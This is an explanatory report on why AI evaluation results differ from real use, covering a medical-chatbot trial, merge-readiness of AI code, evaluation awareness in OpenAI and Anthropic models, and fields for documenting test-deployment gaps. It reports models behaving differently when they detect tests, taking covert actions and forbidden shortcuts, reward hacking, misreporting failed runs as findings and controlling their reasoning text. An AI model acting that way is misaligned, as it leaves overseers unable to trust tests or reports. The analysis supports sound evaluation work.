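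With a chatbot, the user affects the result more, and that effect is harder to observe. Most tests of medical knowledge give the model a complete, well-written description of a case, but a real patient has to write the description without knowing which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

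Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

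When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

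The transcripts show two points at which information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss, of 18 to 32 percentage points, occurred because the models often had too little information or misinterpreted what they had. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out necessary details in 16 of them. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the signs of a brain bleed in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

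The second loss came when participants chose their answers. Models named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but participants left about half of those conditions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were right, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

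Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring. One match was enough to count as correct, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it in more or less detail. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups faced the same scenarios and scoring.

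Bean and colleagues checked whether two of a developer's usual tests would have predicted this. They first gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models generally reached the pass mark of about 60%, and in several cases a benchmark score above 80% corresponded to a score below 20% among participants. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model told to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, well above the human result. How hard a scenario was for the simulated patients did not predict how hard people found it to name conditions, and only weakly predicted how hard they found it to choose a response. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right response either every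 time or never, whereas real people varied.

A trial with people would have revealed the problem, and this one was not expensive. Data collection took under eight weeks, and fees for the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900. Doctors' time, software and analysis would have added to that, but a company about to offer medical advice to the public could afford it. The researchers could discover that people did as well or better with a search engine only because the trial had a control group. A developer that skips such a trial can at least record that it tested the model by giving it complete case descriptions directly, without a user in between.

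### What counts as success

Even a system that works as tested, with its intended users, can disappoint if the test measured the wrong thing. Software is a good place to study this because programmers already judge code by two standards. A developer of an AI coding tool can run automatic tests to check whether new code works. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to merge into the official version, also want readable code, documentation, and further tests to catch future mistakes.

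In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether code that passes automatic tests is also ready to merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that the passing submissions needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken to do such tasks from scratch. By that rough estimate, the agent still did useful work, but less than a "pass" implies.

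The sample was tiny and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) fixed both problems using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. To adjust for this noise in the maintainers' verdicts, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

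After this adjustment, maintainers still scored the models an average of 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests did, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for style, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem at all. The tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a valid solution, so the errors would not cancel out in a larger benchmark. When maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

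The size of the difference in everyday work is less certain. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in its earlier review, so the true difference could be larger. It could also be smaller, because each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24 points should not be subtracted from a current model's score.

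More recent models still do less well when people judge the whole piece of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% of the points on the grading list, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed this work.

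By November, newer versions of both models were available, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two top-ranked models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a top ranking did not mean that a model could do this work as well as Epoch expects its staff to.

These scores are also easy to misread. As Hong and colleagues point out, a model with 65% of the points isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have collected the easy points first. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test informative but lowers the average, so the score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can take over. The standard was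 also set for one small research group's work, so it doesn't carry over to an insurance office.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, in its November update, found models still improving exponentially on some tasks but weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics. If so, the measures of success used in training and in the test both miss work that a computer can't mark, and a high score on automatically marked tasks is weak evidence of how well a model will do the rest of a job.

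A developer can look for such a difference before release by giving some outputs to the people who would use them. METR needed only 15 submissions to discover that passing the tests often did not mean a submission was ready to merge, though it needed many more to estimate the size of the gap. Sometimes a developer can correct the measure itself. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, can reward long answers because they have more chances to include something on the marking list. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI publishes both scores and the answer length, so a reader who disagrees with the penalty can undo it. The correction deals only with length, and a hospital would still have to find out what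 its clinicians do with the answers, because HealthBench Professional grades only what the model wrote.

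## Tests that a model can tell apart from real use

A language model might behave differently in a test than in real use, because anything in the text it reads can change what it writes, and a test often leaves signs of itself in that text. A parcel camera, by contrast, reads a label the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) compares it to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because someone is observing them.

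A developer can reduce other differences by making the test more like the workplace, for example by using dimmer photographs or the right safeguards. This difference arises because the model can tell that it is being tested, and reweighting the results does not remove it. If the model recognised every request as part of a test, no weighting can show how it would have handled the same requests without recognising them.

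The size of the resulting gap depends on how often the model recognises a test and on how much that changes its behaviour. Let a be the share of test cases that the model takes for a test, and b the share of real conversations that it mistakes for one. Let r₁ be the rate of some unwanted behaviour when the model takes the situation for a test, and r₀ the rate when it does not. If the test and real use are otherwise alike, then

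gap = result in use − result in test = (a − b) × (r₀ − r₁)

For example, a hypothetical model falsely reports a task as finished in 2% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of all others. It correctly classifies half of its tests but mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Its false-report rate is therefore 6% in testing and 9.6% in real use. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is the difference in how often it classifies a case as a test (0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45) multiplied by the 8-point difference in false reports. If the model behaved the same in both kinds of case, the gap would be zero regardless of how many tests it recognised.

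### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" to mean three different things. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may mention unprompted that it seems to be in a test, usually in its *chain of thought*, the working text it writes before an answer. It may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The rate of detection on request is a rough upper bound on how often a model recognises a test without being asked, and the rate of unprompted mentions is a rough lower bound. Neither rate measures how much that recognition changes the model's behaviour.

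In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often its model GPT-5.2 detected tests and mentioned them. They compared conventional tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with simulated ones, in which the model writes a new final answer to a real past conversation. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Another copy searched the chain of thought for explicit reasoning that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developer intends. A further monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

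| Transcripts | Approximate number | Classified as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 224,000 (300,000 for stated awareness) | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
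| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. If a model behaved differently whenever it saw such cues, it would also show its test behaviour to some students.

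The near-perfect scores arose partly because the real conversations were all ChatGPT chats without file attachments. Williams and colleagues had excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, and a detector can easily tell a coding exercise from an everyday chat. The 99.51% for MonorepoBench therefore does not show that GPT-5.2 could tell a coding test from a programmer's ordinary work. The low figure for simulated conversations is also unsurprising, since everything in them except the last answer came from real use.

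The 26.80% rate of stated awareness also needs care, because it pools 15 scheming tests with very different rates. One test, "Sabotage safety eval", supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.68%. The combined rate for the other 14 was only about 2%. Eight of the 15 tests had no stated awareness, yet the detector classified more than 99% of the transcripts in each of them as tests. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have found no awareness in those eight.

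### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, covers all three meanings but gives much less detail on the effect. Its main alignment test is an automated audit of about 2,900 investigations, in which another model invents or adapts a scenario and plays the other parts. Anthropic found stated awareness in about 6% of transcripts, substantially more than in earlier models. It generally appeared in the most extreme scenarios. In one blatant fraud scenario, the model's reasoning referred to "a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation". Comparing transcripts with and without stated awareness therefore can't isolate the effect of awareness, because it also compares extreme scenarios with milder ones.

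Anthropic used two methods to look for signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so. As the network processed a transcript, *probes* scored how closely its internal numbers resembled the pattern for, say, a prompt that announces a test. Anthropic also asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the transcript came from a synthetic evaluation. It then used the AUROC, as in the sepsis studies, to measure how well each method's scores separated test transcripts from real coding sessions.

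Both methods, probes and the model's own ratings, most easily identified wholly invented scenarios in which a model also generated the result of every command. Their results differed on more realistic scenarios. Probes could not distinguish scenarios derived from real coding sessions from the sessions themselves. The model's ratings did better on these but failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Anthropic acknowledges that a probe may detect an unrelated concept, and that a question at the end invites reasoning the model may not have done during the test. The comparison set is also flawed because the real sessions came from inside Anthropic and contain signs of that, which may make the model more likely to classify them as tests.

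The card concludes that awareness "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects" but deserves close observation. Probes and ratings both measure whether the model recognizes a test, so neither measures how large those effects are.

Later cards use another measure. The newest covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again one model in two forms, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal states connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36%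 for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

These shares aren't comparable with the 6% for Sonnet 5, which counts what the model wrote. They also aren't recognition rates, because a transcript in which the model recognised the test but did nothing about it scores 5 or less and is excluded from the 43%. The definition mentions an effect on a choice but doesn't specify which choice or how much it changed. The model might have refused a harmful request that it would otherwise have accepted, or it might have added a cautious sentence. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, which is a fair complaint judging by these figures. A count of recognised tests cannot track progress towards Anthropic's stated aim for Claude, which is that it may notice tests but should behave consistently anyway.

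Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### From recognition to a different result

Critics of safety testing sometimes argue that a model can recognise tests, so its results do not transfer to real use. That argument needs four premises:

1. The model can tell this test from real use.
2. It does so during the test, when nobody has asked.
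3. It then behaves differently, by enough to matter.
4. It seldom mistakes real use for a test.

OpenAI's figures support the claim that GPT-5.2 can identify conventional tests and seldom mistakes an ordinary chat for one. They don't support the same claim for tests built from real conversations, which the detector classified as tests no more often than it did real use. It is harder to establish whether a model recognises a test unprompted, because the detector was given the whole finished transcript and a direct question, which a model doing a task doesn't have.

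The evidence is weakest on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues had monitors read the reasoning and actions in each transcript and rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. The differences are large, but the ratings depend on the model's written reasoning, and nobody reran the tests without the metagaming to see whether the decisions changed.

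To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an experiment has to vary the recognition and keep the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that did this by editing the model's chain of thought. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed reasoning about a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. The effect was statistically clear but incomplete, and the speaker did not fully know why it was incomplete. One guess was that some recognition remains after the visible words are deleted. Another was that many factors influence the model's behaviour at once, and the test is only one of them.

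A small experiment on the newest Claude model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a scenario that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a line at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line | Difference |
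|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The two models are only one version apart, so a developer can't assume that an effect measured on one release holds for the next. If Fable 5.2 recognised the trap in some of the runs without the line, then 34% understates the rate in runs where it didn't. For example, if it recognised the trap in a quarter of the runs without the line and behaved in those as it did with the line, the rate in the rest would be 43%.

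peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had been the most telling one in an earlier experiment. The main result comes from a single scenario, and announcing a test is a blunter cue than most tests contain. There is some supporting evidence from outside the traps. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of traps, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it also exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark, where nobody had set a trap. On that slim evidence, the low rate in traps may say more about the traps than about the model's honesty.

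Recognising a test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem point out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if real consequences seem absent. Their method finds the internal pattern linked to test awareness and strengthens or weakens it, so an evaluator can measure the effect without relying on what the model writes. A model that recognises a test can still behave badly. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of stated test awareness that the evaluator Apollo Research had seen. It called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still took covert actions in them.

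### Awareness that nobody counts

A low rate of stated awareness does not show that a model rarely recognises tests, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that stated awareness had fallen since Opus 4.5, although other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. thezvi predicted that later models would detect tests better and mention them less, but agreed that awareness was not yet distorting results much. Sonnet 5 did not follow that pattern, as its rate of stated awareness was higher. Measures of stated awareness can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that one measure rose for that model while another fell.

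Another reason to doubt written reasoning as evidence is that a model may be able to control what it contains. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the contents of its chain of thought, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose a test has a published misbehaviour rate of 2%, and the model says in 6% of runs that it is being tested. Assume the worst case, in which it never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognised only that 6% of runs, the misbehaviour rate in the rest would be 2.1%. If it also recognised others without saying so, bringing the total to 43%, the rate in the rest would be 3.5%. If the total were 90%, the rate would be 20%, ten times the published figure.

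But the objection concerns only how often models recognise a test. Recognition that a model does not mention affects the result only if it changes the model's behaviour, and a critic who wants to dismiss the test still has to show that it does. Because recognition can go unmentioned, a developer also cannot treat a low count of mentions as evidence that the effect is small.

### What a record can say about awareness

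An evaluation awareness rate of 6% is close to useless on its own, because the same model could score near 100% when measured with a detector. A report needs to state how the rate was measured and which tests and real conversations were compared. If it claims that recognizing a test changes the model's behaviour, it also needs to include the rate of the unwanted behaviour with and without recognition, how the tester altered recognition, and the direction of the change.

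For Fable 5.2, an entry based on peralice's experiment could include the finding that telling the model it was in a benchmark reduced shortcuts from 34% to 7% in one trap scenario, so similar tests may make the model look better than it is in use. It would also list what the experiment did not measure: how often the model recognised the trap unprompted, and whether the effect extends to ordinary work. For GPT-5.2, the entry could give the detection rates and the monitors' ratings, with a note that the size and direction of any effect have not been measured. Writing "no effect found" would be wrong, because OpenAI's comparison did not include an experiment that could have found one.

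## What a useful record of a difference contains

A useful record describes one difference between evaluation and real-world use in enough detail for a depot manager, for example, to plan around it or dispute it. Product documents often include a warning such as "performance may vary in real-world conditions", but this is true of every machine learning system, so the manager learns nothing about the depot from it.

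Suppose the parcel company is about to install its camera system at a depot that sorts 20,000 parcels a night. An engineer measures the light over the conveyor belt in lux, a unit of brightness (a well-lit office desk gets about 500). The company then adds this entry to its development record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition tested | Version 3.2 read 10,000 photographs of labels, 10% of them lit at under 100 lux |
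| Condition expected | About 95% of the depot's labels will be under 100 lux, mostly between 40 and 60 |
| Evidence for the mismatch | Light-meter readings at the belt on three nights in October 2026 |
| Claim affected | "Reads 96.2% of labels correctly", in the sales brochure |
| Direction and size | Worse: a forecast of 80.9%, which is a gap of −15.3 percentage points, or about 3,800 misread labels a night instead of 760 |
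| Confidence | High that accuracy will fall, moderate about how far. Chance alone gives a margin of 2.4 points either way |
| Action | The depot will fit brighter lamps in January. Until then, sorters check every label that the system marks as doubtful |
| Owner | The company's head of testing |
| Date | 4 November 2026 |
| Reopen if | The depot changes its lamps, the company changes the model or camera, or a check of 400 labels finds accuracy below 76% or above 86% |

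The forecast weights the two test accuracies by the depot's mix of light, which gives 0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × 80 = 80.9%. With this entry, the manager can roster extra sorters or postpone the installation until the new lamps are up. A manager who remembers that half the lamps were broken in October can also tell the company that its readings were unusual. Nobody could correct "performance may vary" in this way, because no observation would contradict it.

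### Limitations, intended uses, disclaimers and residual risks

A company can fill several pages with true statements about its system without recording a single difference.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the night depot still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | "The system reads labels less accurately in poor light" | How far its own accuracy will fall below 96.2% |
| Intended use | "For sorting parcels in indoor depots" | Whether the company tested in light like its own |
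| Disclaimer | "We do not guarantee accuracy at customers' sites" | Anything about accuracy |
| Residual risk | "After the sorters' check, some parcels will still go to the wrong city" | Whether the advertised score applies there |

A limitation describes the system, so it remains true even at a depot with bright lamps, where it does no harm. A difference is between two sets of conditions, so the same limitation can produce a gap of 15 points at one depot and none at another. A residual risk is the harm that remains once safeguards are in place. Hiring more sorters would reduce that risk, but the light would still differ from the light in the test, and the camera would still misread one label in five.

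Developers who follow a template can easily miss the distinction. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest a detailed list of fields for a model's public documents, which includes intended use, out-of-scope use, limitations and weaknesses found in testing. Any risk analysis should also describe the known residual risks. The list has no separate field for a mismatch between test and use, though two optional fields come close, one for results under distribution shift and one for the purpose of the test data relative to the intended use. The parcel company could complete all of these fields without comparing the lighting in its photographs with the lighting in its customers' depots.

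Under the draft, any interested group can write a "profile", which adapts the template to an industry, a technology or a level of risk. A profile can add fields and make optional ones required. A logistics trade association could therefore add a field for known differences without waiting for NIST to do so.

### Known, suspected and unexamined differences

The light at the depot is a known difference because the engineer measured it. Handwriting is a suspected difference because the test photographs included only printed labels, and the depot serves many small online sellers, who may well write addresses by hand, but nobody has counted the handwritten labels there. Nobody has considered whether the depot's dust will cloud the camera lens over a year, so that difference is unexamined.

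People can know about a difference without knowing its effect. For example, the depot's parcels move past the camera, while those in the test photographs were still, but the company hasn't measured how many labels the movement blurs.

An unexamined difference is worth recording. If the record doesn't mention dust, a reader can't tell whether the company tested a dusty lens and found no problem or never thought of it. A year later, a new engineer may assume the lens was tested and was fine. The entry "Lens dust: not examined, would need a camera that has run for several months" makes clear that nobody tested it and describes what a test would require. Mitchell and colleagues similarly asked developers to explain why a model card gave no results for a relevant factor, such as lighting for the smile detector.

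The list of unexamined conditions needs a limit, because 200 items would be no more useful than a disclaimer. A sensible rule is to include a condition only if someone who knows the work has a reason to think it could change the result. A sorter would mention dust and torn labels, but probably not the colour of the walls. Each item also needs a reason why it was not examined. Otherwise, a vendor could use "not examined" to avoid questions whose answers might hurt sales.

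### What supports each field

The Playbook that accompanies NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, suggests actions for developers. Its chapter on testing, *Measure*, advises them to "document differences between measurement setting and the deployment environment(s)" (Measure 2.3). Measure 2.5 covers the limits on how far results extend beyond the conditions of development. Under Measure 1.1, developers also list the risks they will not measure and justify each omission, which supports recording what nobody has examined. In mid-2026 NIST was revising the framework and planned to update the Playbook afterwards.

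The advice on differences is one line long and doesn't specify any fields, so a developer could follow it and still write very little. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer more detail in their research on automated driving, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions under which data from real use can support a comparison between systems. Each of its five requirements addresses a common mistake.

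| Requirement | The mistake it prevents | Matching field in the parcel entry |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability in question and check that the measure represents it | Treating a count of events as a measure of safety | Claim affected |
| State how many opportunities for failure there were | Blaming a busy system for having more failures | Size of the effect |
| Define the conditions to which the claim applies | Extending a result to places where nobody tested it | Conditions tested and expected |
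| Document how people collected and classified the observations | Mistaking a difference in reporting for one in performance | Evidence |
| State who holds the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are | Accepting an interested party's figures without scrutiny | Owner |

Lin and colleagues present an argument but no experiment, and they leave open how well the contract transfers beyond driving. They also wrote the contract for comparing systems, whereas the parcel entry follows one system into a new setting. The requirements still apply because the entry compares two measurements taken, or to be taken, in different ways.

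A useful record describes the conditions tested and the conditions expected in use in the same unit. For example, readers can compare 10% of labels under 100 lux in the test photographs with 95% in the depot, but they can't compare "some dim photographs" with "a rather dark depot".

In automated driving, engineers define an *operational design domain*, the range of roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself. The general term is *operating conditions*, the stated range of circumstances in which a developer intends a system to work and has evidence that it does. Lin and colleagues treat that range as part of the claim, so a crash rate measured on dry city streets applies only to those conditions. NIST likewise suggests, under Measure 2.5, that developers define operating conditions before validating a system, and log the input and settings whenever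 someone tries to use it outside those conditions.

For the parcel system, the operating conditions might be printed labels on stationary parcels in light of at least 40 lux. The depot's moving belt is outside these conditions, which is enough to justify an entry. The depot's lighting is within them, since the company tested 1,000 dim photographs, but the lighting alone lowers the forecast by 15 points. A depot can meet every operating condition and still have a large gap, because a range doesn't show how often each circumstance within it occurs.

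**Evidence.** Records from real use also have limitations. Companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to report *disengagements*, when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Lin and colleagues point out that each company chose its own vehicles and routes, and that the reports left out private roads, simulation and some testing in other states. A company might have had few disengagements because its system was better or because its roads were easier. In US federal crash data, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

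A depot's error log can be equally misleading. If sorters correct misread labels without logging the errors, the log will show few errors no matter how badly the system performs. The evidence field therefore needs to include both the figure and the method used to obtain it.

**Claim affected.** A developer may publish dozens of scores, so the record should name the one that the difference affects, so that readers know which to trust less. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) identifies each reported score exactly by tracing it through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection that combines several of them, the single benchmark, a subset of its questions and the scoring rule. In the paper's example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions of a benchmark called MATH-500. If a tutoring company's pupils mostly ask about basic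 geometry, that difference affects this claim but not the model's coding scores.

Reuel and colleagues based their wider framework on a review of 52 papers, then refined the tool through interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. It covers a test's design, preparation, execution, later use and publication. The design stage includes the intended context, and the preparation stage includes checks for leaked test questions and for a model's awareness of the test. The execution stage includes logs of each run and any changes made along the way. A developer who kept all this would have most of the "condition tested" field ready. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct it, because 96.5% of the published results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

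The claim also determines which differences matter. The lamps matter for the claim "reads labels correctly", but the number of sorters on the night shift may matter more for "gets the vans out on time". Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to start with the claim or decision and then ask what evidence it needs, because people who start with the data they have tend to answer a different question.

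**Direction and size.** Knowing whether a difference will make results better or worse is useful even if nobody can estimate by how much. A manager who knows only that movement will make results worse can at least plan a trial before relying on the system. An estimate of the size needs a denominator. If one depot reports 500 misread labels and another 2,000, the second may handle more parcels. Lin and colleagues cite a study that could compare crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers because the company knew its driverless cars had travelled 7.14 million miles. Public crash databases don't include the distance travelled.

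**Confidence.** One word can't describe the company's confidence, because it differs for each claim. The company is sure that the depot is darker, almost sure that accuracy will fall, and less sure by how much. The 2.4-point margin covers only the chance selection of the dim photographs. Movement could lower accuracy further, so an entry that gave the margin without mentioning movement would make the estimate look more exact than it is.

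**Action and owner.** The company could improve the model, ask the depot to change its lamps, add human checks, refuse the sale or accept the difference. "No action" is an acceptable entry if it comes with a reason. NIST's Playbook advises developers to set acceptable performance limits in advance and decide what to do when a system falls outside them, such as using human review or warning users.

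An owner is the person who has to act when the entry reopens. Naming one is compatible with Amironesei and Dunietz's advice against making one person responsible for documentation, because their advice is about the writing, which needs the knowledge of many specialists. The engineer can supply the light readings and a statistician the margin of error, while the head of testing remains answerable for the entry.

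**Date and reopening.** The record needs both the date of the readings and the date of the entry, because an entry from November may rest on a visit in March. The conditions for reopening work best when they include numbers. The Playbook includes a suitable question for setting them: how much shift or drift from the original performance is acceptable? The company must also collect the necessary data from the first night. If it doesn't log the light level, it won't be able to tell in spring whether a drop in accuracy came from the lamps or from something else.

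### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this advice a legal requirement for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A parcel reader would normally not be high-risk. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

| Provision | What the developer of a high-risk system must do | Fields it supports |
|---|---|---|
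| Article 11 and Annex IV | Prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It includes the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures used, signed and dated test reports, and the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups | Condition tested, claim, owner, date |
| Article 13 | Give deployers instructions that contain the accuracy found in testing and expected in use, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | Condition expected, claim, direction |
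| Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy and its measures in the instructions | Claim, action |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a record of differences, because it connects the tested accuracy to the circumstances of use. It does not expressly require an estimate of how much each circumstance affects accuracy, so a developer could write "poor image quality may reduce accuracy" and argue that this is enough. A hospital would have good reason to ask for an estimate of the reduction as well.

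These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI within products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices.

### A model with no single deployment

The parcel company could send an engineer to the depot, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has no equivalent place to visit and can't fill in a single "condition expected" that covers every use.

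It can write conditional entries instead. Each covers one difference that many deployers will share, and a deployer picks out those that apply. The trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people consulted chatbots about imagined illnesses, contains enough for such an entry:

- **Applies to:** any product in which patients describe their own symptoms.
- **Condition tested:** the model received complete case descriptions written by doctors.
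- **Claim affected:** "names a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases".
- **Direction and size:** worse. In a trial with 1,298 adults, those who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases.
- **Confidence:** good on direction, low on size, because the models date from 2024 and the participants weren't ill.
- **Reopen if:** someone repeats the trial with a current model or with real patients.

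A developer can't write a record for every use. It makes sense to start with uses that involve many people or in which a mistake could do serious harm, and to list other broad groups of uses as unexamined.

Conditional entries go out of date with each model version. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for instance, made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and a much smaller one to GPT-6 Astra, so an entry copied from the older model to the newer one would have greatly overstated the policy's effect to a customer building an agent without it. The estimates in these entries also can't be added together. If a deployer removes the policy and serves users in another language, the combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only a test of that combination can measure it.

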